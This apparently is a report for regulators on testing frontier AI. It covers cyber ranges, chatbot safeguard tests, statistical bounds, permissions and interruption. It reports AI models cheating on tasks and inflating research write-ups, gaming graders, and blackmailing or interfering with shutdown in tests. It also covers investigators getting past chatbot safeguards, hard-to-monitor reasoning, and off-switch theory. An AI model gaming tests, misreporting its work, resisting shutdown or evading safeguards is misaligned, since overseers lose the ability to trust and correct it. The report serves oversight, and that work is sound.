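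Barnett would go further and count a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or to help build a system that would. Evaluators can't test every possible modification, but for an open-weight model, testing only the version the developer published is clearly not enough.

Developers usually sort test results into the levels set by their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. An authority that uses levels should write down before testing which results would place a model in each level, since a bad score is easy to explain away afterward.

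### Choosing tasks that stand for it

Most tests use tasks that a program can mark. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task of this kind, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. A program can check the text at once, so testers can easily repeat the task many times.

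AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports a 73% success rate for the Anthropic model on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch later reported 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two Mythos Preview figures probably come from slightly different sets of tasks. They differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

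Difficulty levels can mislead too. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so an official who saw only the medium results might wrongly conclude that the models could not solve the hard ones.

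Isolated tasks also don't test whether a model can link one step to the next. A real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Ranges are slow and expensive to build, and AISI had only two in the spring of 2026.

In expert red-teaming, experts in a field try to get something dangerous out of the model and change their approach as they go. They find weaknesses that nobody thought to write a task for. But the result depends heavily on who the experts are and how long they have, and a second team may not be able to repeat it. If five experts fail in a week, other experts, or the same five with more time, might still succeed.

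### Tools and effort

Testers usually put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and keep track of its work. A poor scaffold can hide much of what the model can do. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, where the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

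Results also depend on how much computation a model can use, which testers usually limit by capping the number of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, explains that the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow suite so that it can compare models over time, and that this understates what they can do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve beyond that.

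The World Internet Conference wants countries to produce test evidence that is comparable, interpretable and reviewable, and found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions. Testing with a fixed, modest budget makes results comparable over time, but it can understate danger because an attacker will spend as much as the attack is worth. An authority therefore needs scores from fixed-budget tests to track progress and separate scores from tests with a generous budget to judge danger.

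Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test without them measures what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its protections, while a test with them measures what a customer can get today.

### Comparing the model with people

A beginner who succeeds at a dangerous task with a model's help might have succeeded with just a search engine. A randomised trial can measure how much difference the model makes. Researchers randomly assign untrained volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, such as a routine laboratory procedure. The difference between their success rates is the model's uplift.

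Suppose each group has 40 people, and 8 succeed without the model (20%) and 14 with it (35%). The uplift is 15 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points, so the true uplift could plausibly lie anywhere from −4 to 34 points. The trial has not shown that the model helps, but it has made an uplift of, say, 50 points very unlikely. Halving the margin takes four times as many volunteers, and by the time 320 people have finished in the laboratory the developer may be selling a newer model.

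A cheaper comparison uses the time people need to do a task. In AISI's version, each task in the narrow suite is labelled with the time an expert would take. Over a third of these times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI then uses the model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the task length beyond which its chance of finishing falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, which means that it would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes.

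In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The measure is rough, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the best models depend on very few tasks.

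### Counting successes

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If the chance of success on each try is *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 5% chance per try, 20 tries give 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
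| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 5% has to be the model's chance of solving one particular task. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but a hundred tries at each task wouldn't help it solve any more of them. A published average doesn't show which is the case, so an authority should ask for the results on each task. Irregular, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one of its suites at least once.

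Whether retries are possible also depends on the harm. Someone can ask a chatbot for a plan any number of times but may be able to carry it out only once. Each failed attack on a computer network may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in four. If its chance of success were 26% per try, it would fail all ten tries about 5% of the time. An attacker with that success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 tries.

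Deciding what counts as a success can be difficult. When METR (2026), a research nonprofit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR measures the length of task a model finishes half the time. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and any one of them would be nearly meaningless without the scoring rule.

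### Attacks on three simulated networks

Results on AISI's ranges can change quickly. The Last Ones is a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model completed it in that round. The hardest range is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on December 1.

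| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

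With ten runs each, the difference between three and six successes could be luck. AISI also counts the steps the model completes in each run, which is more informative. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. From such partial results, an authority can see that a model is getting close before any model completes the attack.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the cyber range Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours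 and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A much weaker model, with a 5% chance of success per run, would still give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 runs, which would cost $3,360 at the median price. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more reliable than that. It succeeded in all 12 runs, which a model with a true success rate of 78% would do only about one time in twenty.

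AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would perform differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders seems more important than the setup error, since a real team could cut off a compromised machine during a 15-hour attack. But many organisations, including many hospitals, have no one watching their networks overnight.

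### What a customer can get from a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four chatbots with their safeguards on. It published the findings on November 18 as *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most used and assigned each one a scenario at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two scenarios concerned a bombing and two an attack on the electrical grid.

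All four chatbots produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards triggered included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to something less harmful than GAO had asked for. Even if each prompt had only a 1% chance of getting something dangerous through, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. Real prompts aren't independent, because users learn from each refusal and companies can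 suspend users, but a high refusal rate isn't enough against someone persistent.

GAO's test shows that ordinary users can get round the safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped. GAO says that the information was not new and that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This compares the chatbots with people working without AI, but GAO ran only four tests, one for each chatbot, so no group without a chatbot attempted the same task. The investigators were also professionals, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed can vary with the user's experience.

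The results can't be used to rank the products, because each product was tested only once and the scenarios differed. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the test. Repeating it on the current versions would be a fairly easy way to check that claim.

### Inventing a training method

A model that could do AI research without people might speed up the development of more dangerous models, so developers and governments want to know how close models are to doing this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could match a recent discovery they had not seen. The discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000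 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

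Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the good ones, although their working shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Keeping the best runs inflates any noisy measurement. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but people still had to check every result. Authorities will increasingly receive reports written by models, and they should ask for the logs as well.

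The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch AI measured the models against a published success, and most human researchers with 3,000 hours of computing wouldn't produce one either. Still, the result shows that these two models could not reliably replace the people who make such discoveries. MINT Research describes similar evidence from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project in which human authors graded papers by AI agents and rejected them. It is worth recording predictions before the runs, as the CRUX researchers did.

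Epoch AI can't reuse its test unchanged on newer models, because their training data probably included the paper describing the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. These models still fell short of the original, which suggests that they find it hard to carry out an idea as well as to come up with one. But their scores are no longer evidence of whether they can invent a method, and each new round will need a discovery that the models haven't read about.

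### What tests miss

Once all models score nearly perfectly on a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them, which researchers call saturation. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. AISI's narrow suite has much the same problem. Without the token cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The models also beat the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tried them on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges.

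Testers often have only days with a model before its release, though they could use weeks. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it soon afterwards. In four days, testers can run an existing range many times in parallel, but they can't build a new one, improve the scaffold after watching the model fail, or recruit volunteers for a trial. Only two consecutive runs of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would fit into that period.

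Models can also become more capable after the test. AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower within weeks of its first report, and the model's name had not changed. New tools or longer runs can have the same effect. An update that lets the hospital's scheduling agent write and run its own code could make the previous month's test irrelevant.

Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

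### What a score can rule out

One view is that no one can yet translate these scores into levels of risk. Risk depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed against real defences, and how much damage they would do. A capability test measures only part of the second factor. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also cautions that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. AISI says that its time horizons don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

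Evidence from outside the laboratory helps only a little. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. The cyber scores had therefore reflected a real capability. But defenders can repair disclosed flaws, so the increase could mean more security or less. High scores also lead to real-world results at different rates in different fields. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI has sped up discovery, finds a sharp acceleration for software flaws, some for mathematics and no dramatic one for optimisations such as faster algorithms.

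An authority doesn't always need to estimate the level of risk. If a harm requires a certain skill and the model plainly lacks it, the model can't cause that harm alone, however many people want it to. METR used roughly this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had no reliable estimate of the model's time horizon, but it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Epoch AI's later results are consistent with that conclusion.

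This reply is sound only under conditions that testers don't always meet. The task has to be easier than causing the real harm, or failing it proves little. When Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model also needs good tools, a generous budget and many tries.

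A conclusion that AI systems lack a dangerous capability goes out of date as new models are released. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy test, but four months after OpenAI published Sol's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. Open-weight models catch up later. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far on the test The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. An authority that rules out a danger for today's open-weight models should probably plan to check again within six months.

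A high score, by contrast, proves that a model could cause a real harm only if the test is at least as hard as causing that harm. Zero Energy is better secured than many real networks but has nobody defending it, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes don't prove that it could take over a particular hospital's network. But given those successes, the health authority can't assume that it couldn't. If the scheduling agent runs on a model of that strength, the authority has enough reason to keep the agent's account away from the patient database's controls without first estimating the probability of an attack.

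## Judging whether a system stays within its limits

An authority has to judge how a system behaves in daily use as well as what it can do. Reliability refers to how often the system fails at work it is allowed to do, such as when the hospital's scheduling agent books a patient for the wrong day. Controllability covers both whether the system stays within its limits (its instructions and permissions) and whether it accepts interruption, which includes not working around an order to stop.

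| What to judge | Evidence to ask for | For the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failure rate for each task, with the number of trials and how testers chose them | Errors per 1,000 bookings, cancellations and messages, counted separately |
| Obedience to limits | Inventory of permissions; share of actions logged and reviewed; time to detection | Every account and database the agent can use, who reads its logs, and how soon |
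| Acceptance of interruption | Results of interrupting the agent during realistic work | How often it stopped, how long it took, and what it did in between |

The developer can supply some of the reliability figures, but only the hospital has the inventory and the logs. The main AI laws don't require deployers to report what they let agents do, so an authority may have to write these requests into its own contracts or licences.

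### Failure rates by task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on 12 measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well when a request is reworded, a date format changes or a tool fails. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed.

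As in capability tests, an average doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Suppose two hospital scheduling agents each succeed 90% of the time. One fails at random, while the other fails only at bookings that need an interpreter, which make up a tenth of its tasks and which it always gets wrong. For a task with success rate *p*, Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the other scores 1. The hospital can give interpreter bookings to a clerk and use the consistent agent for everything else, but it can't know which of the erratic agent's bookings to check.

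The study calculates its safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 2% of tasks therefore scores 0.995, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 0.5% of tasks. The hospital would surely prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An authority should ask for both figures and read the severe cases one by one.

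### What a clean test record proves

The worst failures are often too rare to appear in a test at all. The formula for repeated attacks applies here with *p* as the failure rate: the chance of no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Statisticians have known about such bounds for decades, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites papers from 1934 and 1983.

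| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3 million | One in a million | Up to 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. How much they matter depends on volume. If a hospital uses an agent that passed 300 trials to handle 500 bookings a day, there could be up to five failures a day, which its staff can probably handle. If a health service runs the same agent a million times a day, there could be up to 10,000.

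Each failure during a test increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails. A developer may be tempted to discard a batch that contains a failure and start again. An authority should therefore ask for the results of every batch, including those run before the developer fixed a fault, because a system with a 1% failure rate has nearly a two-in-three chance of completing at least one of 20 batches of 300 trials without a failure.

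A scheduling agent could complete three million trials in a simulated hospital. If each trial took a minute, 100 copies running in parallel would finish in about three weeks. People or software would then have to check all three million results, and the trials would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats resemblance to real use as a separate condition, and adds that good results must reflect more than the system having learned to pass the test.

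Developers that publish a failure rate of zero often don't give enough detail to check any of this. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result concerns repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Gemini report allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

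Ordinary testing cannot rule out the rarest and worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation also analyse how a system can fail, and the US nuclear regulator has modelled thousands of possible failures in reactors. Nobody can yet draw up a comparable list of failures for a large language model.

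Skilled attackers can get more evidence out of fewer trials. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, imagines a red team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure would then be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.05% and not 0.1%. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. An authority would have to measure them for a real team, perhaps by including models with known faults among those tested, because a team that breaks 90% of all models, safe or not, provides no evidence either way when it fails.

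### Permissions, logs and the time to detection

An inventory of permissions lists everything an agent can reach, including accounts, databases, payment methods, message channels and other agents it can instruct. For each entry, it should record whether software enforces the limit or the agent has only been instructed to respect it. A hospital that tells its scheduling agent not to delete records is relying on the agent to obey, whereas giving the agent an account that can't delete records prevents deletion however badly the agent behaves. Rabanser and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that bought something without the required confirmation from its user. An enforced limit prevents this sort of failure.

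Where the hospital relies on the agent to obey a rule, it has to find violations afterwards. Suppose it logs all the agent's actions, reviewers read a random 2% of them, and the agent breaks a rule five times a day. On average, a reviewer will first see a violation after ten days, by which time the agent will have broken the rule 50 times. There is a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than three weeks. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they read, the average doubles to 20 days. Complete logs are therefore weak evidence of oversight unless the hospital can also say how much it reviews, how good the reviewers are, and how long detection took in a trial with planted violations. Reading every cancellation and very few routine reminders would probably catch the serious cases sooner for the same effort.

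Logs should record an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, because a reviewer who reads only the reasoning may miss a growing share of what led to those actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

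### Why an agent might accept interruption

Testers can directly check whether an agent accepts interruption by interrupting it at awkward moments, such as halfway through moving a clinic to another day. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference wants operators to have human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown available. A test should cover each of these, since an agent that accepts a full stop might still try to finish its task after losing one permission. Even if the agent accepts all 300 interruptions in a test, its true refusal rate could still be about 1%.

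*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to help explain when an agent has reason to accept interruption. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the good act and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

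Now let the human misjudge at rate *e*, blocking good acts and allowing bad ones equally often. The value of deferring becomes

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

which is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. A human who is wrong half the time makes deferring worth 2, and a robot that cares only about the human's good would do better to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

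Confidence also weakens the robot's incentive to defer. If the robot puts the chance of a good act at 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than 4% of the time. A robot that is certain the act is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a different version of the game, that when the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

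Designers can't simply make robots very uncertain about what people want, because such robots wouldn't be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A scheduling agent that asked a clerk about every booking would save the hospital no work. The clerk would probably start approving everything, and then deferring would be worth 4, the same as acting without asking. An authority can check for this by asking how many of the agent's proposals staff refuse. If they have refused none in six months, the approval step may be providing no oversight.

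The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot must aim at the human's good, be uncertain what that is, and treat the human's choice as evidence about it. If the robot regards the switch as a random event, it never does better by deferring. The human must also be fairly good at judging the robot's action, which is harder when the robot knows things the human doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

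Later work disputes the assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does may not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

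Today's models may not fit the game. Post-training doesn't directly set a model's goal. The resulting model may pursue what its users want, may have learned what earns a reward, or may have a set of habits with no clear goal. The game shows that deference can be rational for a certain kind of agent, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model resembles that agent.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

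Developers train models to behave well in a limited set of situations and hope that the behaviour carries over to the rest. Anthropic tested this after earlier models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour in the test fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour, and to about 1% with more data.

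Training of this kind did not improve results as much in separate audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It matched the 1% result with about one twenty-eighth as much data, even though the examples did not resemble the test, and it did best in the broader audit.

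Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can mislead an authority. Anthropic had trained the model on dilemmas resembling its own test. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations but had detected when it was being tested. An official who saw only that score would not have known about either problem. Authorities should keep some test scenarios secret from developers and ask whether developers trained on anything similar to the others.

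In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the May study tested older models and found that only some methods carried over. But together they mean that training a model not to do something is a weak assurance that it won't. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that two models with the same final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had seen earlier.

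A model may also behave well because it expects a reward for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. A model that tries to satisfy its developer acts the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, whenever the developer and grader favour the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They kept these claims out of the prompt, where the model might have recognised a test.

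Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. Late in training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that customers used, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. Still, the experiment shows how a model could pass every test of obedience for a reason that no longer applies when nobody is grading it. In the off-switch game, such a model would defer to the human only as long as it expected the grader to approve.

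How an agent's teammates behave can matter as much as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents who saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

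Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop agents who saw it from cheating too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, a line saying that an audit had reversed that decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings from honest agents also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did once the record showed that it had. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

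The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran 14 of the 17 experiments on a single model, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because the same model under the same rule behaved differently depending on what its teammates had done. If the hospital's scheduling agent shares a record with agents for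 billing and transport, an authority that tests each agent alone will miss this effect. The authority should test them together, with some bad work already in the record.

Models in some experiments have interfered with their own shutdown, and researchers disagree about what that shows. On one reading, any competent agent with a goal would do the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even an agent with no fear of death could resist shutdown if being switched off would leave its task undone, and Thornley's theorems suggest that this tendency is hard to prevent by design. Kutasov and colleagues instead attribute the blackmail in their own tests to gaps in safety training, which left the model treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in fiction tend to act. In a related test, the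 model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Those results favour the second reading for these particular models, but they don't rule out the first, because the same training could also weaken a real tendency to protect a goal. If the model is acting out a story, interference should become rare when the test looks like routine office work, whereas if it is protecting its task, interference should become more common the more of the task a shutdown would prevent. An authority can vary both conditions in its own interruption tests. Interference in a realistic setting counts against a system whatever its cause, because a patient whose appointment disappears is no better off if the agent was acting out a story.

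### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. It brings together test results, permissions, logs and interruption tests, and has to explain why they are enough. For the hospital, the main claim might be that the scheduling agent can't wrongly cancel more than 40 appointments before staff stop it. The argument could run as follows:

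1. The booking software accepts at most 20 cancellations an hour from the agent's account.
2. Staff notice a run of wrong cancellations and block the account within two hours, including at night.
3. The agent has no other way to cancel an appointment.

None of these steps depends on the agent's good behaviour, so the hospital can support them with a test of the software limit, some unannounced drills and a complete inventory of permissions, rather than three million clean trials. This approach works only where someone can cap the damage, and even one message about a cancer diagnosis sent to the wrong patient would do harm. For messages like that, the hospital would have to prove a very low failure rate or keep the decision with a person.

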